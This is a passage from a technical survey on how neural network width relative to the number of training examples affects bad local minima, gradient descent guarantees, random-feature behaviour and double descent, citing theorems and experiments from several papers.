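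A small example shows how their construction works. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels 0, 3 and 0. Each neuron is a sigmoid with an offset b_j, so the network is f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j x + b_j). Every w_j is zero, every b_j is negative and every a_j is positive, with the a_j scaled so that the network outputs 1, the average label, for every input. The errors are 1, −2 and 1, and their squares sum to 6.

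Now change all the weights slightly, and let Δ(x) be the change in the output at x. The new sum of squares is

6 + Δ(−1)² + Δ(0)² + Δ(1)² + 2[Δ(−1) − 2Δ(0) + Δ(1)]

The bracket is positive if the new function curves upwards across the three points and negative if it curves downwards. The sigmoid curves upwards at negative arguments, and the a_j stay positive after a small change. Each neuron therefore adds zero or a positive amount to the bracket, and the loss cannot fall. These weights are a local minimum at any width, even though other weights fit the labels exactly once the network has three or more neurons.

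This example needs special labels, because tilting the function slightly would lower the loss if the labels at −1 and 1 were different. The general theorem also needs labels chosen to suit the minimum. It covers networks of any depth with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer, nearly all smooth activations and almost all inputs, provided that n exceeds d²/2 + 3d/2. Ding and colleagues removed the restriction on labels for sigmoid networks with m ≥ n, one-dimensional inputs and more than five examples, where the set of labels that allow a bad minimum has positive volume.

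Ding and colleagues first proved that, for suitable activations, wide networks trained on one or two examples have no bad minima, and they conjectured that this was true in general. Their proof failed at three examples and three neurons, which led them to the counterexample.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, prove that ReLU networks with offsets have bad local minima for every target function that is not affine (a linear function plus a constant), at every width of two or more. If the offsets are so large that every neuron is active on every input, the network computes an affine function. Small changes to the weights and offsets leave it affine, so the best affine fit is a local minimum.

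If every neuron is inactive on every input, the output is constant, and setting it to the best constant gives another bad minimum. Only the output offset has to take a particular value, so in a network with 30 neurons and 19 input coordinates, which has 631 weights and offsets, these minima form a set of at least 630 dimensions. Training that starts with every neuron inactive can only adjust the output offset, so it ends at one of them. However, each added neuron makes such a random start less likely, because all the neurons have to be inactive, so the existence of bad minima at every width does not mean that training often reaches them.

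### Wide networks have no enclosed basins

In the sigmoid example, the network can leave the bad minimum without the loss ever rising. If every b_j rises from −1 to 1 while the a_j shrink to keep the output at 1, the loss stays at 6. The sigmoid curves downwards at positive arguments, so tilting half the neurons one way and half the other then lowers the loss.

Li and colleagues prove that there are no bad basins when the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, for any continuous activation and any convex loss. They define a basin as a bounded, closed set of weights with higher loss everywhere just outside it. For smooth activations, a tiny change to the inner weights gives Z rank n, and changing only the output weights can then lower the loss steadily to its global minimum. If the original weights were in a bad basin, a small enough change would leave this path unable to get out without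 the loss rising, so no such basin can exist. They extend the result to ReLU by approximating it with smooth functions.

They also show that the threshold is exact for one-dimensional inputs. For any n distinct inputs of this kind, there are labels and a network with n − 1 neurons that has a bad strict minimum, meaning a single point with higher loss all around it. The example does not rule out that a smaller width is enough for inputs with more coordinates.

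In a related result, other researchers showed that for widths above n, some continuous path leads from any weights to a global minimum without the loss ever rising. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), who describe this result in *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay*, point out that part of the path may be flat, and gradient descent can stop there. A guarantee about training therefore has to account for the path that gradient descent takes.

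### From n² weights towards n

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, study two-layer networks with fixed output weights and random initial inner weights. For smooth activations and random inputs, they prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the number of inner weights, md, is at least a constant times n². The error shrinks by a constant factor every n/d steps or so. For ReLU, the proof needs md to be of order n⁴/d². Both results assume that n lies between d and a multiple of d². If the proof assumes only that the examples are some minimum distance apart, the width needed for ReLU rises to n⁹ or more.

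The proof relies on the Jacobian, the matrix of how each of the n outputs changes with each weight. At the random start, the Jacobian has rank n, and only a large change could lower its rank. During training, the weights move a total distance of order √n, whereas their initial length is about √(md). In a wide enough network, this movement is too small to lower the rank. The extra width makes the guarantee possible by keeping the weights close to where they started, as in lazy training.

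Oymak and Soltanolkotabi do not think that n² weights are necessary. In their experiments, gradient descent fitted the data once the number of weights exceeded n by a constant factor. Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, narrowed this gap using a weighted form of gradient descent on networks with smooth activations. They describe the number of weights they need as linear in n, although their set-up assumes a width of at least order n, up to logarithmic factors. They also say their guarantee is not limited to lazy training.

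### Why n/d neurons might be enough

The Jacobian also shows why a width well below n could be enough. Let r be the vector of the network's errors on the n training examples, and let J be the network's Jacobian, with one row per example. The gradient of the squared loss is proportional to Jᵀr. If J has rank n, Jᵀr is zero only when r is zero, so any point where the gradient vanishes has zero training loss. The rank argument of Livni and colleagues uses only the derivatives with respect to the output weights, which give J one column per neuron. The inner weights give d columns per neuron, so J can reach rank n with about n/d neurons.

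Karhadkar and colleagues report that in 2016 Soudry and Carmon proved a result for leaky ReLU networks with md ≥ n. For almost every dataset, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero loss, but the proof required adding a form of random noise to the neurons. Karhadkar and colleagues don't add noise, but their result allows some exceptions.

The space of inner weights divides into activation regions, each with a pattern of zeros and ones that records which of the m neurons are active on which of the n examples. Within a region, the derivative of f(x_i) with respect to w_j is a_j x_i if neuron j is active on example i, and zero otherwise. These derivatives form row i of the Jacobian J, so if no neuron is active on some example, that row is zero and the rank of J is below n. For almost all inputs, the pattern alone determines the rank, as long as no output weight is zero.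 Random patterns rarely make the rank fall below n, because a random s-by-s matrix of zeros and ones is singular with probability at most about 0.71ˢ when s is large. If md ≥ n and the width m exceeds a constant multiple of log(n/(εd)), at most a fraction ε of the patterns allow a bad minimum in the interior of their region.

For n = 200 examples with d = 19 coordinates, the requirements compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms.

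| Source | Guarantee | Requirement | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karhadkar and colleagues | most activation patterns allow no bad minimum | md ≥ n | 11 |
| Livni and colleagues | output weights alone can fit the labels | m ≥ n | 200 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | gradient descent succeeds, smooth activation | md ≥ n² | 2,100 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | gradient descent succeeds, ReLU | md ≥ n⁴/d² | 233,000 |

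The first row is weaker than it looks, because "most" refers to all 2^(mn) patterns, including those that no weights can produce. When n is larger than d, nearly all patterns are impossible in this sense. With 200 examples and 19 coordinates, a neuron can produce only about one in 10³⁴ of the 2²⁰⁰ patterns. Even if the exceptions make up only one per cent of all patterns, they could include every pattern that weights can produce.

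Karhadkar and colleagues close this gap in two cases. If d ≥ n and the inputs have no special alignment, every pattern occurs. If the inputs are one-dimensional, the researchers can list the patterns that occur, but the width then has to grow like n log n. In this second case, they also show that most regions contain a global minimum if the network has at least 2n log(2n/ε) neurons with positive output weights and as many with negative ones, or about 8,500 in total for 200 examples and ε = 1%. In higher dimensions, a region without bad minima may contain no minimum, so training would have to continue into another region.

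For dimensions in between, they measure regions by volume instead of counting them. If the inner and output weights are Gaussian, J has rank n with probability at least 1 − ε when

m ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1)

The number γ measures how well the neurons can separate the examples, and it is at most ½. Even at ½, the formula requires 288 neurons for the running example, which is more than one per training example. It requires fewer neurons than training examples only on larger datasets. With 100,000 examples, 1,000 coordinates and the same γ, it requires fewer than 800 neurons.

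Their experiment suggests that the true requirement is smaller. They drew Gaussian inputs and random weights 100 times for each combination of m, n and d, and recorded how often J had rank n. As the width increased, J went abruptly from almost never having rank n to almost always having it. With d fixed, the width at which this happened grew in proportion to n, and more slowly for larger d. When d grew in proportion to n, that width stayed constant. Both results fit a threshold near n/d. However, they measured the rank at random weights, and training can move the weights to where the rank is lower.

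### Far fewer neurons for well-separated classes

Fitting exact numerical labels is harder than putting examples into two classes. For labels of +1 and −1, Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* that a width of order log⁴(n) is enough for gradient descent to classify all n training examples correctly after about n steps (ignoring logarithmic factors). They use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which approaches zero as the output f(x) grows in the direction of the label y.

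The proof uses the fact that the most negative curvature of the training loss is no worse than −LR²/√m times the loss, where m is the width, L bounds the second derivative of the activation and R is the largest input length. The loss therefore gets closer to convex as the network gets wider and as the loss itself falls. The proof requires the width to exceed a multiple of the fourth power of the distance to weights with low loss. Because the logistic loss falls exponentially as outputs grow, this distance grows only like log n.

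The result requires a smooth activation, fixed output weights and data that the network can already separate when linearised around its random starting weights. The linearised network must be able to classify every example correctly with a margin of at least γ by moving its weights in some direction, and the required width grows like 1/γ⁴. These assumptions exclude arbitrary labels. When the number of examples n is very large, a network with log⁴(n) neurons has far fewer weights than examples, so it could not fit random labels.

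The constants are also large. Taheri and Thrampoulidis apply the theorem to a noisy version of the XOR problem, in which two coordinates determine the class and the others are random signs. Ten coordinates allow only 1,024 different inputs, but with the margin they prove for a smoothed ReLU and 1,000 training steps, their formula gives a required width of more than 10²¹. The true margin may be larger. The theorem shows that the width need not grow quickly with n, but it gives no usable width for a problem of this size.

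### Weight decay raises the requirement

These results concern only the training loss. Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which makes global minima much harder to reach. Every exact fit is a global minimum of the unpenalised loss, but when a small penalty is added, training has to find a fit with nearly the smallest possible weights.

Boursier and colleagues prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a width of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) log(n/ε) is enough for all but a share ε of the nonempty activation regions, counting their boundaries, to contain a global minimum and no bad minimum. The proof starts from a global minimum with at most n + 1 active neurons, each of which has a particular activation pattern. Any region that includes all of these patterns also contains a global minimum, so the network needs enough neurons for a random region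 to include them all by chance.

One neuron can have at most 4 Σ C(n−1, i) patterns, summed over i = 0, …, d−1 and counting the sign of its output weight. For n = 16 and d = 4 this is 4(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) = 2,304. Collecting 17 particular patterns with 99% probability then takes about 17,000 neurons, from 2,304 × log(17/0.01). The table gives the same calculation for other small datasets.

| Examples n | Coordinates d | min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) | Patterns per neuron | Width for 99% of regions |
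|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 32 | 220 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 256 | 1,700 |
| 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 2,304 | 17,000 |
| 16 | 8 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 490,000 |

With 200 examples and 19 coordinates, the number of patterns per neuron exceeds 10²⁵.

For some data, a better proof could not remove the need for far more width. If the inputs are at right angles to each other, the share of regions that contain a global minimum is at most m/2^p, where p is the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is larger. With 20 labels of each sign and 1,000 neurons, that is less than 0.1%. Boursier and colleagues show that, on such data, gradient descent with very small steps misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m/2^p, whatever the scale of the starting weights. By contrast, they cite a result that about log n neurons are enough to fit orthogonal data exactly without weight decay.

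Their experiments with Gaussian inputs, up to 16 examples and labels from a ten-neuron teacher show a similar threshold. Few regions contained a global minimum until the width reached the number of examples, and then nearly all did. The share of regions with bad minima reached about a tenth below this threshold and was close to zero beyond it. Most regions in the narrower networks therefore contained neither kind of minimum.

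Even a very wide network can miss the global minimum if its weights start small. Boursier and colleagues construct datasets with n = d ≥ 3 on which this happens at every width m ≥ 2 with probability at least 1 − (3/4)ᵐ, a bound that approaches 1 as width grows. Early in training, each neuron either turns towards one common direction or becomes inactive. The network ends up behaving like a single neuron and fits the data almost perfectly, although neurons in two different directions could do so with smaller weights. Boursier and colleagues expect their landscape result to be relevant when the starting weights are large, because the activation patterns are then still nearly random when the network first fits the data. Their experiments support this, but they have no general proof.

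Missing the global minimum may matter little in practice. The network still fits the data, but it is an open question how much larger than necessary its weights are and how test error is affected.

Reaching the global minimum can also be undesirable. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, multiply the output of a two-layer ReLU network of width m by m⁻ᵃ and set the weight decay to m^(−δ). If δ is smaller than a, the only global minimum at large enough widths is the network with all weights zero, because the penalty for producing an output of a given size grows in proportion to m^(a−δ) and eventually outweighs any improvement in fit. With one-dimensional inputs, this happens once m^(a−δ) reaches the larger of the absolute values of Σ x_i y_i over the positive inputs and over the negative inputs. For example,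 if that value is 20, a = 1 and δ = ½, a width of 400 is enough.

Whether training finds this useless minimum depends on the algorithm. Eshima and Yamada trained networks with 64 to 2,048 neurons on a small dataset about yacht resistance and on images of handwritten digits. The weights collapsed to zero under stochastic gradient descent, as predicted, but not under AdamW, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight. Eshima and Yamada leave the reason open. A theorem about global minima is therefore of limited use without a model of the algorithm. Adding neurons without rescaling the penalty can also make the global minimum worse.

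### Why the two positions arrive at such different widths

Claims about a few extra neurons rarely contradict claims about widths tied to n, because they concern different data and different minima. Ding and colleagues choose labels to fit a minimum they designed beforehand. Safran and Shamir generate labels with a teacher network whose weight vectors are perpendicular. Neither setup represents typical data, and a bad minimum for specially chosen labels is no evidence that ordinary tasks have one.

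The counterexamples also include every minimum, even those where all the neurons are identical or inactive, while Safran and Shamir count only the points where random starts end up. Their count matters more to someone training a network, but it cannot rule out rare failures or failures on other data. The small-weight result of Boursier and colleagues partly answers the objection that training may not reach the bad minima, since random starts do reach the bad point in their setting. But that point is bad only because its weights are larger than necessary, and its training error is close to zero.

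The number of examples may explain most of the remaining difference. If a student and a teacher each have 17 neurons and 17 input coordinates, the student has md = 289 inner weights. With 200 training examples, md exceeds n, and the Jacobian argument suggests that the student could usually fit them all, perhaps without learning the teacher's function. With millions of examples, md is far below n, and the training loss closely resembles the population loss, whose bad minima trap most students of this width. One or two extra neurons help greatly with millions of examples but may make little difference with 200. Repeating the stuck-run counts on finite samples of increasing size would show where this changes, but none of these papers reports such an experiment.

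## The case that width beyond the sample count does not lower error on new data

Many proofs that gradient descent can fit any training set assume a network so wide that training is lazy. Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu argue that such a network predicts no better than a random-feature model. In their review, E and colleagues conclude that under the usual scaling "high over-parametrization is indeed a bad thing for these models".

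### Very wide networks follow the random-feature model

*A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) compares a two-layer ReLU network, with both layers trained, to a random-feature model that starts from the same weights. The inputs are unit vectors, the inner weight vectors start as random unit vectors, and each output weight starts at β or −β.

The width they need depends on how well random neurons can tell the training examples apart. They measure this with an n-by-n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the average of max(0, w·x_i) max(0, w·x_j) over random w, divided by n. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is close to zero if two examples nearly coincide. (The full theorem takes the smaller of this eigenvalue and that of a similar matrix.) If the width m is at least of order n²/λ⁴, ignoring a logarithm and a factor for the failure probability,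 then with high probability:

- the training error at time t is at most e^(−mλt) times its starting value, whatever the labels are
- if β is zero or 1/√m, the network's output on any input stays within order 1/(λ√m) of the random-feature model's output, at every time t

The second bound holds throughout training, so early stopping can give the network at most a tiny advantage over random features.

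The theorem applies only to networks whose width is at least of order n⁶, because λ is at most 1/n. For 200 examples, that is about 6 × 10¹³ neurons. Evidence that ordinary wide networks behave the same way has to come from experiments.

The first bound also holds for meaningless labels. E and colleagues gave 50 random inputs random labels between −1 and 1 and trained a network of 10,000 neurons on them. The training error fell exponentially for all six initialization scales they tried. Fast convergence in a very wide network therefore does not show that the network has found a pattern in the data.

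### Why the inner weights freeze

Suppose the output weights start at zero. To produce an output of order 1 together, m neurons each need an output weight of only about 1/m. The gradient for a neuron's inner weights is proportional to its output weight, so that gradient is also of order 1/m.

A wider network also trains faster. The error decays at a rate of about mλ, so it is nearly gone after a time of about 1/(mλ). A gradient of order 1/m acting for a time of order 1/m moves the inner weights by about 1/m². Doubling the width roughly halves the movement of each output weight and quarters the movement of each inner weight vector, which starts at length 1.

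The freezing depends on the errors vanishing early, because the gradient for the inner weights is also proportional to the training errors. Once m reaches n, random features can usually fit every example by themselves, and when they do, the inner weights stop moving. In a much narrower network, the random features leave some error, so the inner weights keep moving.

In a small experiment, E and colleagues trained networks and random-feature models on 50 examples with ten coordinates each, labelled by a single ReLU neuron. With four neurons, only the network fitted the data, and it predicted well on new inputs. With 50 neurons, both models fitted the data, and the network's test error was slightly lower than the random-feature model's but higher than the four-neuron network's. With 1,000 neurons, the two models behaved almost identically.

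### What fixed features cannot learn

Matching a random-feature model does not hurt a network's error on new data if random features suit the target. For such targets, E and colleagues prove that a network wider than n reaches a population loss of order 1/m + 1/√n if training stops early enough. Random features work poorly for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. In high dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so random neurons rarely align with the directions that matter.

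They turn this into a lower bound. Apart from its starting function, a random-feature model trained by gradient descent is always a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. The inputs and the random weights determine these functions before any label is known. The bound considers all targets that a two-layer network of some width could express with weights of total size at most Q. For at least one of them, the model's root-mean-square error is at least

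κQ / (d(n+1)^(1/d))

where κ is a constant. With 200 examples and 19 coordinates this is about κQ/25, which may be small, but it hardly falls as n grows. Halving it takes 2¹⁹, or about 500,000, times as many examples. A network trained with a suitable penalty on its weights has an error bound that falls like 1/√n, so four times as many examples are enough to halve it. Because very wide networks stay close to the random-feature model, they inherit almost the same lower bound.

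The bound concerns the hardest target in a large class. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, show that a single ReLU neuron can be hard enough. They use Gaussian inputs and a target neuron with an offset, and they allow almost any features chosen without knowledge of the target. If a weighted sum of r such features has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then for some offset

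r × (largest output weight) ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

for a constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must therefore grow exponentially with the input dimension. Gradient descent can learn a single neuron easily when it trains the inner weights, although the existing proofs mostly leave out the offset.

The proof uses a zigzag wave that varies along one random direction. The wave's correlation with any function fixed in advance shrinks exponentially with d, so a sum of features can match the wave only if it has exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights. The wave is also a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons, so features that could fit each of those neurons could fit the wave too. At least one of the neurons therefore also requires exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights.

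The result applies only to very precise fits. The target neuron has a weight vector of length d³, so a squared error of 1/50 is tiny compared with its large outputs. For a weight vector of length 1, the same proof applies only to errors below 1/(50d³), or about 0.000003 for 19 coordinates. Fixed features might reach a moderate error with far fewer neurons. The theorem also covers lazy training in which the inner weights move slightly, because the linearised network is also a weighted sum of features fixed at the start.

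### Where networks start to behave like random features

E and colleagues left open whether narrower networks could do better than random features. Ma and colleagues tested this by training networks of different widths on 200 examples labelled by a single neuron.

| Width m | m/n | Test error during training | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | keeps falling after the network leaves the random-feature path | a few become active |
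| 150 | 0.75 | stalls soon after the network leaves that path | no clear activation |
| 2,000 | 10 | stalls early while training error goes to zero | network stays on the random-feature path |

At width 30, the network at first follows the random-feature model. By the time that model stops improving, a few neurons in the network have output weights large enough for their inner weights to move noticeably. These neurons then do most of the fitting, while the output weights of the others shrink towards zero. Ma and colleagues call the two groups activated and quenched. In a run with unlimited data, the activated neurons were roughly those with the largest weights in the random-feature solution.

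Quenching makes a network behave as if it were narrower. When Ma and colleagues trained networks of 50 and 100 neurons on a 40-neuron target, again with unlimited data, about 40 neurons stayed active in each. They see this as the mechanism of implicit regularisation, a preference for simple solutions that comes from training rather than from a penalty. A wider network spreads the same output over more neurons, so no neuron gets a large output weight before the training errors become small.

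The network of width 150 is still mildly over-parameterized but already behaves much like a random-feature model, so the change happens somewhere below m = n. These experiments do not show exactly where. Ma and colleagues sorted runs by eye, according to whether test error kept falling after its first rapid drop or instead stayed flat or rose. They call this criterion subjective, say the distinction becomes fuzzy in between, and do not rule out a third kind of behaviour.

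The paper is also inconsistent about the width of its widest network, which is 0.5n² in the text (20,000 for 200 examples) but 2,000 in the figure caption. The later review by E and colleagues also gives 2,000, so the formula in the text is probably a mistake. Either width is far below what the theorem requires, so freezing occurs at a much smaller width than the proof can guarantee.

All the targets in these experiments are synthetic, and most consist of a few neurons, which favours solutions with few active neurons. When the target was spread over a very large set of neurons, Ma and colleagues found no division into active and quenched neurons. They list the behaviour on practical datasets as an open question.

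### Test error and weight size across widths

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues varied the width while keeping 100 examples with ten coordinates each, and trained every network until its training error fell below 10⁻⁵. The number of parameters matches the number of examples at a width of about nine neurons. Test error changed smoothly there, but rose steeply as the width grew towards 100. It peaked near m = n, where the width equals the number of examples, then fell towards the error of the random-feature model.

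Width beyond the sample count therefore lowers test error compared with a network at the peak, but not compared with a network of about nine neurons. Someone who tested only widths of 100 and above would conclude that wider is better.

Ma and colleagues also measured the path norm, which adds up the sizes of all routes from an input coordinate through a neuron to the output:

‖θ‖_P = Σ |a_j| ‖w_j‖₁, summed over j = 1, …, m

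where ‖w_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's inner weights. A single neuron that copies one input coordinate has a path norm of 1. Two nearly identical copies of it with output weights of 100 and −99 compute nearly the same function, but have a path norm of about 199. Small differences between the copies then cause large changes in the output.

The path norm followed the same curve as the test error, rising steeply beyond the parameter threshold to a peak near m = n. This fits the theory, in which a larger path norm allows a larger generalisation gap, but it does not show that the path norm causes the error. The size of the norm also gives little information about the size of the gap. In their review, E and colleagues note that bounds based on the weight norms of trained networks are almost always too large to be informative.

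The review repeats the comparison with 200 examples and 20 coordinates, averaging over several independent runs. Test error and path norm again rose together between the two thresholds, and the network's error came very close to that of random features as the width increased. A wider survey of combinations of m and n also showed a sharp change with width, but test error hardly varied with m when the network's output was divided by m.

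Ma and colleagues also increased the number of examples n and let the width m grow with it. When m grew in proportion to n/(d+1), the rate at which test error fell did not seem to depend on the input dimension d. When m grew in proportion to n, test error seemed to fall more slowly in higher dimensions, as the lower bound for random features would suggest.

### Why the error peaks at m = n

A random-feature model explains the peak. Its outputs on the training examples depend on Z, the matrix of neuron outputs from the rank argument. When m = n, Z is square and usually has full rank, but it is often close to a matrix of lower rank, so fitting the examples exactly requires very large output weights.

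A small example has two training inputs with labels 1 and 1.1. Three features take these values:

| Feature | First example | Second example | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The model can use one, two or all three features. With all three, many solutions fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights.

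| Features used | Fitted weights | Prediction on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 1 and 2 | −9 and 10 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50, 0.50 and 0.09 | 1.10 |

With one feature, the model cannot fit both labels, so the fit is a compromise between them. With two, it can fit both, but only by using large weights to magnify the small difference between two nearly equal features. A third feature lets the model produce the difference between the labels with small weights again.

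Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, describe how this develops during training. They split the labels into components along the singular directions of Z. For a direction with singular value s, the fitted weight at time t is proportional to

(1 − e^(−s²t/(mn))) / s

When s is small, dividing by s makes the final weight very large. But s² also appears in the exponent, so this weight takes a time of about mn/s² to develop, and the directions that most increase error on new data are therefore the slowest to appear.

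In an experiment with 500 examples, 500 random features and ten coordinates, the test error stayed small from about t = 10 to t = 10⁶ and approached its high final value only after t = 10⁹. The peak at m = n is also narrow. The final error was already much lower at m/n = 0.9 or 1.1, and at m/n = 0.5 or 2 it was only a few times the best error reached during training. Ma and colleagues saw no appreciable overfitting with m = √n or m = n². Researchers call this rise and fall of test error double descent and also see it on image data.

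Trained networks show the same peak because, as E and colleagues explain, they follow the random-feature model early in training. The stopping rule probably made the peak higher. Near m = n, training that stops only at a very low training error has to continue until it has largely fitted the slow directions, whereas training for a fixed number of steps might have ended before the test error rose.

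### In lazy training, width stops mattering early

The position of the peak depends on which weights do the fitting. In the random-feature model there are m of them, so the peak is at m = n. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, study lazy training in which small movements of the inner weights do the fitting. The model is

f(x) = Σ (v_j·x) σ′(w_j·x), summed over j = 1, …, m

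up to a constant factor. Here w_j is the random starting weight vector of neuron j, σ′ is the derivative of the activation function, and v_j represents the small movement of the inner weights. Only the v_j are adjustable, so there are md adjustable numbers. In their experiments the test error peaked near md = n, which is close to the parameter threshold.

They prove that once md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, the test error differs from that of an infinitely wide network by at most order √(n/(md)) times the overall size of the labels, again ignoring logarithms. When the width m equals the sample count n, the square-root factor is 1/√d, so for high-dimensional inputs the test error is already close to its infinite-width limit, and widening the network further can change it only slightly.

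Even an infinitely wide network of this kind can have high error on new data. When the number of examples n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), where d is the number of input coordinates, the network can learn only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less. Montanari and Zhong used inputs with 20 coordinates and a target that varies along a single direction. The target's linear, quadratic and fourth-degree parts account for 40%, 40% and 20% of its variance. With 4,304 examples, which is between 20² and 20³, the theory predicts that the model misses the fourth-degree part however wide it is. With 46 examples, it can learn only the linear part and misses the other 60% of the variance.

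The model still avoids the worst effects of an exact fit because the parts of the activation function that are too complex to help with prediction act like a penalty on the weights. For ReLU and n well below d², interpolation gives about the same test error as linear regression with a fixed penalty, even though that regression does not fit the training data exactly.

These results are consistent with E, Ma and Wu's finding that extra width eventually stops helping, but they differ from each other at smaller widths. As the width grows from just above n/d towards n, test error falls in the experiments of Montanari and Zhong but rises in those of Ma and colleagues. One difference is that Ma and colleagues start training with the output weights at zero, so small changes to the inner weights have no effect on the output at first.

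It is also uncertain how well the lazy model describes real networks of these widths. Montanari and Zhong quote a theorem for smooth activations and fixed output weights which guarantees that a network of ordinary scale matches the model if md is much larger than both n² and n⁵/d⁴. For 200 examples and 19 coordinates, that means far more than 130,000 neurons. They expect a better proof would need fewer, but for now the theorem does not cover mildly over-parameterized networks unless their outputs are scaled up.

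### When good solutions are separate from bad ones

The loss landscape gives another reason to expect that width near or above n makes good predictions harder to reach. In *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023) consider noiseless labels from a teacher network. They call a global minimum perfect if the student network computes the teacher's function everywhere, and imperfect if it fits only the training examples. A set of perfect minima is separated if no imperfect ones lie close to it. Gradient descent with very small steps generally ends at a perfect minimum if it starts near a separated set.

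Their example has two neurons of the form a e^(w·x), two input coordinates and a one-neuron teacher. The student has six weights, so counting weights suggests that six examples are needed to rule out imperfect minima. But some perfect minima separate earlier:

- If one student neuron copies the teacher and the other has an output weight of zero and different inner weights, four examples are enough.
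- If both student neurons have the teacher's inner weights and share its output weight, five examples are enough.

In the case that needs four examples, small changes to four weights affect the output independently: the active neuron's output weight, its two inner weights and the silent neuron's output weight. The silent neuron's inner weights have no effect. Four examples can be enough to detect all four changes. With only three, some combination of changes leaves every training output the same but alters the function elsewhere, so imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close.

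The same count applies to a student of width m that uses k neurons to copy the teacher and keeps the other m − k silent, with different inner weights. All m output weights matter, and so do the d inner weights of each active neuron. Separation therefore requires

n ≥ m + kd

Solutions with a few active neurons and many quenched ones, like those Ma and colleagues found at small widths, have roughly this form. With 200 examples, 19 coordinates and a one-neuron teacher, they are separated up to width 181. From width 182 onwards, which includes every width above n, each has zero-loss neighbours that predict wrongly.

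Luo and colleagues prove separation for a class of smooth activation functions that excludes ReLU, and only for training that starts close to a perfect minimum. They leave open whether training from random weights gets that close. The run at width 150 suggests that it may not. If the count also holds approximately for ReLU, the good solutions were separated at that width, but test error still stalled.

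## The case that width beyond the sample count is harmless or helpful

On image data, networks have often predicted better as they grew wider, long after they could fit every training example. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 40,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They reduced each image to 100 pixels and put no penalty on the weights. On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough to classify every training image correctly. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider than that, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the examples.

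Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks did better simply because they could better express the true function. They trained a network with only four neurons on MNIST (16 on CIFAR-10) and changed every label to match its answer, so that a network of that size could express the target exactly. On training sets of 2,000 images, test error still fell beyond the width needed for an exact fit, even after they changed 5% of the labels at random. Weight decay lowered the error slightly, but wider networks kept their advantage.

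### Double descent

Neyshabur and colleagues reported no peak in test error, whereas Ma and colleagues found a high one. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed the double descent curve to explain both results. In this curve, test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all the training examples, and then falls again.

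The clearest example of extra width helping is a random-feature model trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the width equals the sample count, and the model was useless as a classifier at that width. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value reached with fewer than 10,000. The infinitely wide limit did better than any finite width. The peak was in the same place for other images, speech and text. These comparisons are all between random-feature models, so they do not show that a very wide one beats a narrow network with trained inner weights.

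Belkin and colleagues also trained both layers of a ReLU network on 4,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels each. The network had ten outputs, one per digit, so m neurons gave it 795m + 10 parameters. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one per output per example. A network of that size has about 50 neurons, an eightieth of the sample count. Across their experiments, suitably chosen large models usually beat the best small one.

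The training method complicates the comparison. Each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while networks above the threshold started from random weights. The rule for reducing the step size also changed at the threshold. When Belkin and colleagues started every network from random weights, the results varied much more between runs, but the two descents were still visible. They also note that the peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experiment that tries only a few widths can miss it. That might be why Neyshabur and colleagues saw only a steady fall.

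### Wider image networks, with and without wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested much larger networks. Their main model was ResNet18, an 18-layer image network built from convolutional filters, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Width here means the number of filters, or channels, in a layer. The four stages had c, 2c, 4c and 8c channels, with c up to the standard value of 64. They gave between zero and 20% of the images a random label, then trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data.

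On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then fell again. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and language-translation tasks both produced a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as one way of making a task harder for the model to represent, and do not think it is essential to double descent.

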